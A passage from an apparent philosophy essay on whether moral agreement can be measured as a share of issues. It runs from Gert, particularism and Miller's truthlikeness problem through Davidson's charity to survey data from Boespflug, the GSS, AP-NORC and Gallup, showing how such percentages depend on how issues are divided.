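Gert's examples show that the coarsest answers are not detailed enough. He says everyone accepts breaking a trivial promise to help an injured person. If the answers did not distinguish trivial promises from important ones, anyone who accepted this would also have to accept breaking an important promise to treat a similar injury. His speed limit example also requires more detail, because he expects agreement to depend on how many deaths the extra speed causes.

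The list doesn't specify how precise the amounts in the answers should be, so losing £100 and losing £101 could count as the same harm or as different harms. This doesn't matter much for Gert's purpose, which is to stop people making special exceptions for themselves. Maya can check whether she would let everyone do the same without knowing how many other types there are. But someone calculating the share agreed by giving each type equal weight would get a different figure for each level of precision.

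### Particularism

Jonathan Dancy's particularism is a different reason to doubt lists like Gert's. Dancy argues that a feature can be a reason for an act in one context, no reason in another, and a reason against the act in a third. In one of his examples, a person borrows a book from a friend and then discovers the friend stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks it is no reason at all here.

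Gert could accept much of this, since his procedure considers all ten answers together. Stealing the book violates a moral rule, which might affect the answers to several of the questions. But a particularist would deny that any fixed list could cover every feature that might matter. If the particularist is right, two situations could have the same ten answers and still deserve different verdicts.

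Anscombe's discussion of debts supports this doubt. If a customer orders potatoes and a grocer delivers them, the customer normally owes the grocer money. But exceptional circumstances could change that, for example if the delivery was part of a film. Anscombe says that no theory can fully provide for such exceptions, because someone could always imagine a further context that would change the significance of the last one.

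O'Neill observes that the problem of relevant descriptions affects every approach to ethics except radical forms of particularism, which claim not to judge acts by their descriptions at all. But these forms also give up types, so only individual situations are left to count. This doesn't imply that there is little agreement, since people could agree about every situation they encounter even if no list explained why.

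### The circularity objection

People who disagree about a moral question often disagree about which features matter. When they do, sorting situations by their relevant features means taking a side in part of the dispute being measured.

Gert's first question shows how this happens. Someone who thinks a foetus has the same protection as an adult will say that abortion violates the rule against killing, while someone who thinks it has no such protection may say that abortion violates no rule and so belongs to none of Gert's kinds of violation. Gert acknowledges that people can disagree about whether there is a violation. The eighth question, whether there was a morally better alternative, is even more clearly moral, because answering it requires a moral judgement.

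In *The hedgehog and the Borg*, John Arras (2009) makes a related complaint about Gert's whole system, writing that Gert has "a tendency to find in common morality what he himself put there". Gert claims to describe a morality that people already share, but Arras objects that Gert offers phrases such as "everyone agrees that" instead of anthropological evidence. Arras does call the list of relevant features more or less plausible. His main criticisms are that Gert excludes duties to oneself and recognises almost no general duty to help strangers.

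The second of these exclusions could raise the share of situations people agree on. Gert accepts a duty to help only when someone is almost uniquely placed to prevent a very serious harm with almost no sacrifice. Other failures to help violate no rule unless the person has a special role, such as being a doctor, so a count of violations would leave them out. Arras and Stratton-Lake both think morality requires more help than this. People probably agree about saving a child who is drowning within reach, which Gert's exception covers. They probably disagree more about how much rich people owe to distant poor people, which his list leaves out, so the omitted situations would be more contested than average.

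Arras also argues that the features people consider relevant change over time. Gert had claimed that nobody discusses whether doctors may deceive patients to get them into an experimental treatment that cannot help them, because everyone knows it is unjustified. Arras replies with a case from 1963, when Chester Southam and his colleagues injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly and debilitated patients, some of them mentally compromised, to test a hypothesis in immunology. Southam had federal funding and the support of his profession, and leading journalists ridiculed his critics. New York authorities nevertheless successfully brought charges of unprofessional conduct against him.

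Arras expects Gert to answer that the moral rules stayed the same and only people's views about the relevant features changed. That may preserve the claim that the rules are permanent, but it makes the division into types less stable. Someone who thinks patients' wishes matter will put injections with consent and injections without it in different types, while someone who thinks they don't matter, as Arras says Southam did, will put both in one type.

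The objection is weaker for many everyday situations, where people with different moral views could probably agree on a rough division. Almost everyone would accept that an emergency matters when someone breaks a promise, and that the colour of their car does not. People are least likely to agree on how to divide contested cases, and these cases have a large effect on the share of situations on which people are found to agree.

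### Combining different partitions

The best reply to the circularity objection is to divide situations by every distinction that anyone considers relevant. Any two partitions have a *common refinement*, which puts two situations in the same type only if both of the original partitions do. Two people who divide situations differently can then both state their views without accepting each other's opinion about what matters.

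Suppose Chloe and Dev are judging broken promises. Chloe thinks that all that matters is whether breaking the promise costs anyone anything, and condemns it if it does. Dev thinks that all that matters is whether the person made the promise freely, and condemns breaking it if so. The common refinement has four types:

| Type of broken promise | Chloe | Dev | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely made, costly to break | wrong | wrong | agreed |
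| Freely made, costless to break | acceptable | wrong | contested |
| Made under pressure, costly to break | wrong | acceptable | contested |
| Made under pressure, costless to break | acceptable | acceptable | agreed |

This shows exactly where they disagree, which neither could have described using only their own types. Southam's supporters can give the same verdict on injections with and without consent, which also answers the objection that they and his critics could not describe the same cases.

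If each type has a weight of one and counts as agreed only when everyone gives the same verdict, the share agreed is 50%. But this figure changes when someone introduces another distinction. Farah uses the same four types but divides the first into promises to relatives, friends, colleagues and strangers, because she thinks breaking them is wrong to different degrees. She condemns breaking any of them, and she agrees with Chloe and Dev wherever they agree with each other. The new common refinement has seven types, five of them agreed, so the share rises to 71%, even though Chloe and Dev still disagree about exactly the same promises.

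One could exclude Farah's extra distinctions because they don't affect whether she calls an act wrong or acceptable. Two situations would then be the same type if each person gives the same verdict on both. Situations that everyone condemns form one type, situations that only Chloe condemns form another, and so on. This is the coarsest partition in which each person gives one verdict per type. The verdicts determine it uniquely, so nobody has to say which features are relevant.

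Sorting situations into types by the pattern of people's verdicts is a poor way to measure agreement. With two verdicts and *n* people, there are 2ⁿ possible patterns, and only two of them are unanimous. If every pattern occurs, the share of types people agree on is 50% for two people, 25% for three and about 0.2% for ten. A pattern counts as one type whether it describes most of daily life or one very unusual situation. The share therefore reflects how many different ways people divide, and gives almost no information about how often they agree.

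A common refinement gives people a shared set of types, but calculating a share of agreement also requires a weight for each type. If the weights are additive, so that the subtypes of a type together weigh as much as the type itself, Farah's distinctions would not change the figure, but the refinement does not determine how much weight each type should have.

### Descriptions that contain a verdict

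Some descriptions, like Gert's "unjustified deception", guarantee agreement because they already contain the verdict. "Murder" works similarly when it means wrongful killing, and this affects claims about broad categories of crime.

Two people can agree on such a description and still disagree about every act it might apply to. Suppose Chloe and Dev consider 100 deceptions. Chloe thinks that the first 50 are unjustified and the last 50 are justified, and Dev thinks the opposite. Both condemn unjustified deception, so a survey would measure 100% agreement if its only question were about that type, but no agreement if it had a separate question about each deception.

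This happens because Chloe and Dev use the same words for different sets of situations. "Unjustified deception" cannot be a type in a shared partition until they agree which deceptions belong to it, and deciding that requires the moral judgements the survey is supposed to collect. A better description, such as "telling a patient that an experimental injection is a routine test", would let them recognise the acts before judging them.

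Gert reasonably replies that people also agree about what needs justifying. He says everyone thinks killing, deceiving and breaking promises are immoral without an adequate justification. The claim that deceiving people needs a justification is not true just by definition. Few people would say the same about whistling, and someone who thought people could deceive foreigners for any reason or none would reject the claim.

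If Gert is right, Chloe and Dev agree that all 100 deceptions need a justification, even though they disagree about whether each one has it. They would then agree in 100% of cases when asked whether the act needs a justification, and in 0% when asked whether it is wrong. Gert's claim that people agree on the overwhelming majority of moral decisions and judgements concerns the second question. Researchers could also test his claim about the first by asking people in different societies whether deceiving a stranger requires any excuse.

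## Whether a list of basic questions can fix the count

Chloe and Dev agreed about all 100 deceptions on one question and about none of them on another. To keep the result from depending on the choice of question, one could fix a list of basic questions in advance and count those instead of situations. Each would have a yes-or-no answer, and they would be *independent*, meaning that every combination of answers is possible. The agreement between two people would be the fraction of the listed questions that they answer alike.

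Requiring the basic questions to be independent prevents double counting. Two people who both condemn hunting and wearing leather will also agree that at least one of these practices is wrong, and that hunting is wrong if wearing leather is. Counting these as two further agreements would double the total without recording any new opinion.

Philosophers of science had a similar problem when they tried to measure how close a false theory is to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) uses the example of the number of planets. There are eight, so nine is wrong, but it is closer to the truth than nine billion. Karl Popper tried to define closeness to the truth by comparing the true and false statements that follow from each theory. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under Popper's definition, no false theory is closer to the truth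 than any other. Many philosophers blamed this result on counting every consequence, even redundant ones. Tichý suggested a measure that amounts to counting errors about a few basic traits, but Miller objected that the result depends on which traits someone treats as basic.

### Miller's weather example

Suppose the basic traits of the weather are whether it is hot, rainy and windy, and today it is all three. We can also define two new terms. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. So today's weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. The table shows how many errors three forecasts make under the original terms and under the new ones.

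| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | The same forecast in the new words | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best forecast in one vocabulary is the worst in the other, although each row describes the same weather twice.

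Each new word combines two of the old ones, but that doesn't make the new words defective, because the definitions also work in reverse. Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" as "both hot and Minnesotan, or neither". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the two vocabularies are symmetrical, so any reason for preferring one has to come from outside logic.

### The same reversal in moral views

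In this invented moral version, Ann, Ben and Cara say whether eating meat, hunting and wearing leather are wrong. These three answers determine each person's answers to two different questions, shown in the last two columns.

| | Is eating meat wrong? | Is hunting wrong? | Is wearing leather wrong? | Does hunting get the same verdict as meat? | Does leather get the same verdict as meat? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
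| Ann | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cara | no | no | no | yes | yes |

On a list of the three direct questions, Ann agrees with Ben on two and with Cara on none. On a list of the meat question and the two comparisons, Ann agrees with Ben on none and with Cara on two. Both lists have three independent questions, and anyone who knows the answers to one list can work out the answers to the other.

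The share agreed can change in the same way for a whole population. In a town where half the people think like Ann and half like Cara, every direct question divides the town evenly, so the share agreed is 0%. If the list uses the comparisons instead, everyone agrees on two out of three questions, so the share is 67%. In a town where people think like Ann or Ben, switching from direct questions to comparisons lowers the share from 67% to 0%.

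This works for lists of any length. Suppose a list has 100 independent questions, and two people disagree about the one on eating meat. Each of the other 99 questions can stay as it is, or become a question about whether its answer matches the answer about meat. The two people will disagree about the match if they give the same direct answer, and agree about it if they give different ones. By choosing the form of each question, someone could produce any level of agreement from 0% to 99%. Two people who disagree only about meat could score 0%, and two people who disagree about everything could score 99%. The number of questions stays the same here, whereas splitting types changes the share by adding types.

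Asking every possible question does not help either. The three direct questions have eight possible sets of answers, and a yes-or-no question about them is defined by which of the eight sets get a "yes". There are therefore 2⁸ = 256 questions, including two that everyone answers the same way whatever they think. Any two people with different views give the same answer to exactly half of these, because each question on which they match can be paired with one on which they do not, which differs only in the answer attached to the second person's view. So Ann agrees with Ben on 128 questions and with Cara on 128, which is Popper's problem again. If all equivalent lists are treated equally, two people's views can only be counted as identical or different, with no degrees in between.

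### Choosing the more natural questions

Most people would say that "rainy" describes a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" does not. Some philosophers defend this by holding that certain words pick out genuine properties while others group things arbitrarily. David Armstrong, for example, thought that science would eventually show which properties are genuine. If he is right, we should count errors about rain but not errors about Minnesotan weather.

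"Is hunting wrong?" also seems more natural than "Does hunting get the same verdict as meat?" It is shorter, and people can answer it without having thought about meat. But moral comparisons are much less artificial than "Minnesotan", since people who eat meat and object to fur often have to explain the difference.

Sometimes the comparison even seems more basic. Two burglars with the same record might commit a crime together, and one judge would give each of them a year in prison while another would give each of them five. If the questions are whether each burglar should get more than two years, the judges disagree on both. If the second question is instead whether the burglars should get equal sentences, the judges agree on one of the two. Many people would think equal treatment is at least as basic as the exact length of the second burglar's sentence.

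Another objection is that people may not know which properties are genuine. If rain is a basic trait, someone who learns only that it is raining has a reason to prefer the forecast "cold, rainy, windy" to "cold, dry, windy". They don't have that reason if the basic traits are the Minnesotan ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people could use evidence, perhaps about which properties are involved in causes and effects, to assign each candidate vocabulary a probability, and then use these probabilities as weights.

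The same arithmetic works for moral questions. If someone gives the direct list a probability of 0.7 and the comparison list 0.3, the expected agreement between Ann and Ben is 0.7 × 2/3, or about 47%, and between Ann and Cara it is 0.3 × 2/3, or 20%. It is harder to say what evidence could support those probabilities. Researchers might test which opinions change on their own. For example, they could give Cara an argument against eating meat that does not mention leather. If it persuades her about meat but she still approves of leather, her verdict on leather seems to be a separate opinion. If she changes her mind about both, the opinion that stayed fixed is that they deserve the same verdict. This would at least be evidence about how people think, but it might support the direct list for Ben and the comparison list for Cara, which would leave no single list for comparing them.

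### Choosing the more fundamental questions

Another option is to ask about the principles behind people's verdicts, but the same verdicts can come from different principles. Perhaps Ann and Ben both think killing an animal requires a strong reason, and Ben thinks food is a strong enough reason but sport and fashion are not. Cara thinks animals do not matter morally. Ann is then closer to Ben than to Cara. But perhaps Ann and Cara both think the three practices are all wrong if animals have a right to life and all permissible if they do not. Ann thinks animals have this right and Cara thinks they do not. Ben thinks the right is irrelevant, and condemns hunting and leather because he considers them vain. In this case, Ann and Cara share an assumption that Ben rejects.

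Anyone listing the fundamental questions would need to know people's reasons as well as their verdicts, and would have to decide which principles are fundamental. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about that, just as they disagree about which features of a situation are relevant. A list of only the most general principles would contain the propositions that Leiter counts, and he finds no consensus on those.

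Fundamental questions often depend on one another too. People only need to ask whether food is a good enough reason to kill an animal if they think a reason is necessary. Cara does not, so she has no answer to compare with Ann's. Counting her as agreeing with Ben because both permit eating meat would hide the main difference between them.

### Denying that the lists are equivalent

Tichý replied to Miller in 1978 by denying that the two vocabularies describe the same possibilities. Graham Oddie developed this defence geometrically in 1987. Each set of answers to three yes-or-no questions is one corner of a cube, and two corners are neighbours if they differ in one answer. In the original vocabulary, "hot, rainy, windy" and "cold, rainy, windy" are neighbours. In Miller's vocabulary, the supposed translations of these descriptions are at opposite corners, because they differ in all three answers.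 If a possibility's identity depends partly on which possibilities are its neighbours, at least one of the translations must be wrong. Both sets of distances can then be correct, because they are distances between different possibilities.

For weather, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges a problem with this. Two groups of forecasters could have the same weather and the same evidence, and make forecasts that seem equivalent, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it. To avoid this result, a defender of the measure has to say that some vocabularies are better than others, which brings back the question of which properties are genuine.

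The claim that the lists describe different possibilities seems harder to accept for moral views. Ann does not eat meat, hunt or wear leather, and she condemns people who do. This is true whichever list she answers. If the claim is right, she holds one moral view when she fills in the first questionnaire and another when she fills in the second, although she would do and condemn the same things under both. Her agreement with Ben could then be 67% for one view and 0% for the other without contradiction, but someone who wanted to know how much they agree would still have two answers.

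The geometry does usefully show how much a person would have to change to adopt someone else's view. On the first list, Ben would only have to change his answer about meat to agree with Ann, while on the second he would have to change all three answers. The first list seems the better description if Ben could change his mind about meat without changing his other verdicts.

Peter Gärdenfors proposes that natural properties correspond to *convex* regions, which contain everything that lies between any two of their points. On the first cube, the answers that make hunting and meat alike do not form a convex region, because they include "both wrong" and "both acceptable" but not "only hunting is wrong", which lies between those two. On the second cube, the answers that make hunting wrong fail the same test. Gärdenfors's proposal could therefore select a list only with evidence about which cube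 matches the way people think.

### Davidson's argument for massive agreement

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people can disagree about something only if they agree about a great deal else. If he was right, we might have reason to believe in widespread agreement without relying on a list of questions.

In *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*, Eelink (2014) reconstructs the argument, which starts with someone interpreting an unfamiliar language. The interpreter can observe which sentences a speaker accepts as true, and when, but does not know what they mean or what the speaker believes. If the speaker accepts a certain sentence whenever it rains, the sentence could mean that it is raining. It could also mean that the sun is shining, if the speaker is wrong about the weather every time. The interpreter can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is usually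 right about their surroundings and reasonably consistent. Davidson called this the *principle of charity* and wrote that to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters". Interpreters have to rely on their own beliefs about what is right, so any speaker they come to understand will largely agree with them.

He also argued that beliefs depend on other beliefs. To think that a cloud is passing in front of the sun, Mary needs many beliefs about clouds and the sun. If she thought clouds were a kind of furniture, it would be unclear whether she was talking about clouds.

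Critics reply that this requires agreement only about concepts, such as what clouds are. John and Mary could share the concept of a cloud and still disagree about nearly everything happening in the sky. Davidson could answer that there is no sharp line between knowing what "cloud" means and knowing which things are clouds, because an interpreter learns the meaning by seeing what people apply the word to. Charity still leaves room for error, because its aim is to understand the speaker as well as possible. Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas note in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson* that an interpreter sometimes has to attribute false beliefs to a speaker to make sense of the speaker as a rational person.

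Eelink observes that Davidson did not make explicit what he meant by "generally true" beliefs or "as much agreement as is needed", although "most matters" sounds like a proportion. There is no clear upper limit to the number of beliefs a person has. Someone who believes that there are eight planets presumably also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. Saying that a randomly chosen belief is probably true does not help, because choosing at random requires a weight for each belief. Eelink concludes that Davidson's claim is about a person's beliefs as a whole. Any one of them may be false, but the person's general picture of the world cannot be fundamentally mistaken.

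Even if beliefs cannot be counted, a particular disagreement still requires some shared beliefs. Two people who disagree about whether a coat is leather must share enough beliefs about coats and leather to be talking about the same thing. They may agree on a great deal, but without a way to express that agreement as a percentage, it cannot support the claim that people agree on, say, 95% of anything.

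Much of this shared background is not moral either. Ann and Cara both have to recognise cows, coats and rifles, and they could do so while giving opposite answers to every moral question on the first list. Davidson's argument applies most directly to beliefs about what people can perceive around them. Extending it to morality requires the further claim that people cannot share the concept of wrongness unless they apply it to many of the same acts.

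### Charity and moral disagreement

In defending moral realism, Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, considers the related claim that if *n* people hold conflicting moral views and none has special evidence, each has at most a 1 in *n* chance of being right. The philosopher Sharon Street argues similarly that evolution might have led people to admire infanticide or to value plants more than human beings, and that with so many possible outlooks, it would take great luck to have the correct one. Dogramaci replies that these outlooks conflict only if they involve the same moral concepts. If a community applied its word for "wrong" to very different acts, the word might express a different concept. He is not sure, for example, that ancient Egyptians and Aztecs disagreed about whether it was "permissible" to remove the heart from a human sacrifice.

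Dogramaci examines two versions of charity. One attributes to people the beliefs that make them right as often as possible, within certain constraints, and the other attributes the beliefs that make them as rational as possible. Gilbert Harman and Street use the first to support relativism, while Robert Williams uses the second to argue that rival moral communities really disagree. Dogramaci rejects both arguments.

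The 1 in *n* figure also depends on a choice of unit, because it counts whole moral views. Ann, Ben and Cara have three different views, so at most one of them is right about everything. If Ann is, Ben and Cara may still differ in how close they are to the truth, and which of them is closer depends on the list of questions.

Charity can make moral agreement look greater than it is. If a translator treats communities with very different verdicts as having different concepts, the comparison leaves out their answers. The remaining communities will tend to agree because the translator selected them for having similar verdicts.

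Charity can also require the kind of counting that Miller criticised. A translator might ask islanders about ten acts to find out what their word "dop" means. If it means "wrong", the islanders agree with the translator about seven acts, and if it means "unlucky", they agree about eight. A translator who aims to maximise agreement will choose "unlucky", and the survey will have found no moral opinions. But the translator could have divided one of the acts into four narrower ones. If "wrong" fits the islanders' use of "dop" for that act and all four parts, and "unlucky" fits none of them, then "wrong" fits ten acts out of thirteen and "unlucky" still fits eight. The translator will then choose "wrong", and the survey will have found 77% moral agreement. A good translator would also look at whether the islanders blame people for doing what is dop, or try to avert bad luck afterwards.

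Dogramaci distinguishes disagreement about whether something is true from disagreement about what to do. If one group would carry out a human sacrifice and another would try to stop it, they are in conflict whatever their words mean. Gert's claim that people agree on most moral matters is partly about which acts people would allow. Researchers could test that part by asking which acts people would permit, prevent or punish. The answers would depend less on how "wrong" is translated, but researchers would still have to choose which acts to ask about.

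## Opinion surveys that divide one issue into several

Survey researchers also choose how finely to divide each issue, so one survey may have a single question about abortion and another seven. This choice affects real results more than invented ones, because splitting an issue usually changes people's answers as well as the number of types.

Boespflug's 2025 surveys of philosophers are the most direct evidence that people who study ethics agree more than they seem to. He ran them to test an argument that disagreement deprives people of moral knowledge.

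### Why sceptics need numbers

The philosopher Sarah McGrath calls a belief CONTROVERSIAL if someone denies it and the believer has no more reason to think that this person is mistaken than to think the mistake is their own. She argues that our beliefs about hotly contested moral questions, such as whether abortion or eating meat is permissible, are CONTROVERSIAL, and that CONTROVERSIAL beliefs are not knowledge. She concludes that we do not know the answers to these questions.

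Her argument relies on a version of *conciliationism*, the view that people should become less confident when they learn that an equally reliable person, or *peer*, disagrees with them. In *The epistemology of moral disagreement*, Cosker-Rowland (2017) examines what this view implies for moral beliefs. Some theorists, including Leiter, give special weight to disagreements among philosophers (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

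Boespflug replies that it matters how many peers are on each side. If ten friends work out a restaurant tip and nine get the same answer, the nine can reasonably conclude that the tenth made a mistake. Kieran Setiya had warned that routine disagreement among peers would lead conciliationists to a "devastating" scepticism about ethics. Boespflug argues that this scepticism would follow only if disagreement were balanced, with similar numbers on each side, and widespread, affecting many or most issues.

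McGrath's conclusion about any particular belief requires only that disagreement on that question be balanced. Someone who thinks third-trimester abortion should be legal gains no support from philosophers' agreement about gun laws. The larger claim that disagreement undermines most of ethics also depends on how widespread disagreement is, which is measured by the share of issues on which people agree. Anyone who makes or denies that claim therefore has to decide how to count issues.

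### Boespflug's two surveys

For his first survey, Boespflug recruited 409 philosophers through popular philosophy channels, including Leiter's blog, and kept the 364 who had a doctorate or master's degree in philosophy. About nine in ten specialised in ethics or claimed competence in it. People who respond to such invitations may not be typical, so for the second survey he randomly selected ten American universities with doctoral programmes in philosophy and eighteen colleges with philosophy departments. He invited 136 ethicists from these institutions, and 48 took part.

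Some questions had five options: accept a position, lean towards it, lean towards the opposite, accept the opposite, or "unsure/no opinion". Others offered "yes", "no", "it depends" and "unsure/no opinion". Questions about the law generally offered "legal", "illegal" and "unsure/no opinion". The second survey asked about morality as well as legality wherever both made sense, because someone can think an act is wrong without wanting to ban it.

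Boespflug often reported only the answers for and against, leaving out people who were unsure. He reasoned that undecided people are neutral and do not count as peers who disagree. This makes sense for his purpose, but it raises the measured agreement. Suppose 45 of 100 philosophers answer "yes", 15 "no", 30 "it depends" and 10 "unsure". "Yes" has 45% support among all 100, but 75% among those who answered "yes" or "no". Leaving out "it depends" is harder to justify than leaving out "unsure", because people who choose it often do have an opinion, that the question should be split.

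Boespflug found that answers were roughly balanced on "a decisive minority" of about 100 issues, including the best general theory of ethics, the main justification for punishment, third-trimester abortion, keeping animals in zoos, and race or gender preferences in hiring. Most other issues had a clear majority, although he acknowledges that "consensus" is sometimes too strong a word. He therefore uses a much lower threshold than the 90% in many of the earlier examples.

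### Abortion counted in different ways

In the first survey, among those who gave an opinion, support for legal abortion was 91% in the first trimester, 82.5% in the second and 51% in the third. It was 93% when the pregnancy resulted from rape or incest, and 91% when the child would be born with a life-threatening illness. How much agreement someone finds depends on which of these items they include.

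| Items counted | Agreed at 80% | Agreed at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three trimesters | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Three trimesters and two circumstances | 4 of 5 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Two circumstances only | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

At the 90% threshold, adding the two circumstances to the trimesters turns a minority of agreed items into a majority.

The five items are not a partition, because an abortion in the first trimester after rape falls under both "first trimester" and "rape or incest". A partition would combine each of the three trimesters with each of four sets of circumstances (rape or incest, a life-threatening illness, both, or neither), giving 12 types. Boespflug's five percentages are not enough to determine how many of the 12 would count as agreed. For example, someone who supports legal abortion after rape but opposes it in the third trimester has not said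 whether a third-trimester abortion after rape should be legal.

The Texas Politics Project's *How much time should a woman have to obtain a legal abortion* (2022) asked about one such combination: how long a woman should have to obtain an abortion after rape. Respondents' answers imply whether they would allow it at each stage of pregnancy, and the stages do not overlap. The table leaves out the 9% who did not know.

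| Stage of pregnancy after rape | Would allow abortion | Would not |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 weeks | 88% | 12% |
| After 6 weeks, up to 12 | 64% | 36% |
| After 12 weeks, up to 24 | 48% | 52% |
| After 24 weeks, up to 36 | 39% | 61% |
| After 36 weeks | 36% | 64% |

If the only question is whether the law should ever allow abortion after rape, 88% say yes, so the share of types with agreement at an 80% threshold is 100%. If each stage of pregnancy is a separate type, only the first meets the threshold and the share is 20%. Adding items about circumstances raised the share among Boespflug's philosophers, but splitting one of those circumstances by stage lowers it here.

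Splitting the question is still useful for McGrath's argument because it shows that a philosopher who supports legal abortion in the first trimester agrees with about nine in ten of the surveyed philosophers, while one who supports it in the third trimester agrees with about half.

### Which issues Boespflug included

Boespflug's best defence is that he mostly chose issues known to be contentious, which should lower the level of agreement he finds. His list includes capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and meat-eating, all of which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as common examples of moral disagreement. If philosophers mostly agree even about these issues, they probably agree more about ordinary ones.

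This is good evidence against the idea that philosophers are evenly divided about everything controversial, but it does not establish the share of issues on which they agree, because he divided some issues more finely than others. On guns, for example, he asked about stricter laws in general, background checks, waiting periods, high-capacity magazines, the minimum age for buying a gun, court-ordered confiscation and sales to dangerous people. Philosophers largely agreed on these. If all items are weighted equally, gun laws count seven times, while the best general theory of ethics, which matters most to Leiter, counts once.

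A single question about eating meat can also be misleading, because answers would depend partly on which kind of farm people imagined. The dominant view among philosophers was against eating factory-raised meat, but their answers were very different when Boespflug asked about humanely raised meat.

The second survey also asked about chattel slavery, subjecting children to dangerous labour, and imprisoning or killing people for their religious beliefs or lack of them. All its participants condemned all three. Adding slavery alone to the five abortion items would raise the share of items reaching the 90% threshold from 60% to 67%, and adding all three would raise it to 75%.

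Boespflug's better reason for discussing these acts was that philosophers could know slavery is wrong even if a single dissenting peer were enough to rule out knowledge. But unanimous agreement among 48 people does not show that all ethicists agree. If 6% of ethicists dissented, a random sample of 48 would contain no dissenters about one time in twenty.

Politics may explain some of the agreement, since about ten times as many participants were liberal as conservative. Boespflug replies that conservatives often took positions associated with liberals. In the first survey, for example, 55% of them thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage. This suggests that the answers did not simply reflect party loyalty, but only 10% of conservatives in that survey were pro-choice. The second survey adds little evidence, because most of its percentages for conservatives are multiples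 of 25, which suggests that it included only about four of them.

### The public on abortion

The General Social Survey (GSS), which the research organisation NORC has used to track American opinion since 1972, has separate questions about abortion for different reasons a woman might want one. NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists seven items: a defect in the foetus, a risk to the woman's health, rape, poverty, being unmarried, not wanting more children, and any reason at all. The same list has five items about police officers striking a man, but only one about capital punishment.

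In 2024, 431 people said abortion should be legal for any reason (*abanyg*) and 216 said it should not, so 67% of those who answered were in favour. In the 2021 survey, support was 60% for any reason, 83% after rape (*abrapeg*), and 54% for an unmarried woman who does not want to marry the man (*absingleg*). If agreement on an item requires at least 80% of respondents to give the same answer, the share of items with agreement is 0% when only "any reason" is counted and 33% when all three are. These percentages come from raw counts, without the statistical weights that would make the sample represent the country.

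Support for abortion for an unmarried woman was six percentage points lower than support for abortion for any reason, even though anyone who accepts the second should also accept the first. Different numbers of people answered the two questions, which may explain part of the gap, but people may also judge a woman differently when they are told something about her. PBS reported a similar pattern in a 2024 poll by the Associated Press and NORC. About half of those who supported abortion "for any reason" also thought their state should not allow it after 24 weeks.

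AP-NORC's 2025 poll had both a broad question and narrower ones. In AP-NORC's *Support for legal abortion remains strong*, 25% wanted abortion to be legal in all cases, 38% legal in most, 27% illegal in most and 9% illegal in all. The same answers can support very different claims:

- If each of the four answers is a separate verdict, the most common has only 38%.
- If "all" and "most" are combined, 64% want abortion to be legal in all or most cases, after rounding.
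- If the question is whether abortion should ever be legal, about 91% say yes, since only 9% want to ban it in all cases.

Roughly two-thirds chose one of the two answers containing "most", so they thought some abortions should be treated differently from others. According to CFJC Today's *Most US adults still support legal abortion*, at least eight in ten respondents to the narrower questions supported legal abortion for a fatal foetal abnormality, for a serious danger to the patient's health, and after rape or incest, while about half supported it for any reason. At a 75% threshold for agreement, respondents agreed on three of the four narrower questions but not on the broad one.

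Researchers often choose survey items because they are in dispute. In *Updating a Time-Series of Survey Questions*, Cowan, Hout and Perrett (2024) propose that experts on abortion first set out the current and likely future terms of debate, and that survey experts then write and test new questions. This keeps a survey useful to people who study the debate, but undisputed cases may never become items. Gert made a similar complaint, that people rarely talk about what they agree on. NORC's *What's New in 2024* describes a follow-on survey of 1,065 people, conducted from August to October 2025, with an expanded set of abortion questions.

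### Gallup's twenty acts

Most of these questions concern the law, but each year the polling company Gallup asks Americans about morality. Interviewers read a list of acts and ask whether each is "in general" morally acceptable or morally wrong, regardless of whether it should be legal. Gallup also records when people say that it depends on the situation, but interviewers don't offer that answer. In 2026, 1% of people gave that answer about gay or lesbian relations.

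The Deseret News (2025) concluded from Gallup's 2025 list that Americans agree on more issues than they disagree on, which is true if a majority counts as agreement. In Gallup's 2026 results (*Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*), majorities called nine of the twenty acts acceptable and eight wrong. Abortion, doctor-assisted suicide and medical testing on animals had no majority.

At a threshold of 75%, however, respondents agree on only four acts: affairs (89% call them wrong), human cloning (86% call it wrong), birth control (83% accept it) and polygamy (77% call it wrong). The figures for cloning and polygamy come from Newswav's *America grows more socially conservative*.

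Gallup has also sorted the acts into five groups: sex and marriage, animals, life and death, sexual orientation and gender, and other behaviours. Its review left out doctor-assisted suicide, which fits best under life and death. The table compares agreement on the twenty acts with agreement on the five groups. A group counts as agreed only if every act in it does.

| Threshold | Twenty acts | Five groups |
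|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 17 (85%) | 3 (60%) |
| 75% | 4 (20%) | 0 (0%) |
| 90% | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |

Another method gives each group a fifth of the total weight and divides it equally among the group's acts. At the 75% threshold, this lowers the agreed share from 20% to 12%, because all four agreed acts are in the two largest groups, where each act gets less weight.

Pooling the answers within each group hides almost all the agreement, as it did for the invented cases of taking a car. The Biblical Recorder lists the proportion of Americans who accepted each act in 2025. Averaging them within each group gives 47% for sex and marriage, 47% for animals, 49% for life and death, 52% for sexual orientation and gender, and 49% for the rest. Americans then appear almost evenly divided on every group of issues, although 90% accepted birth control and 8% accepted affairs.

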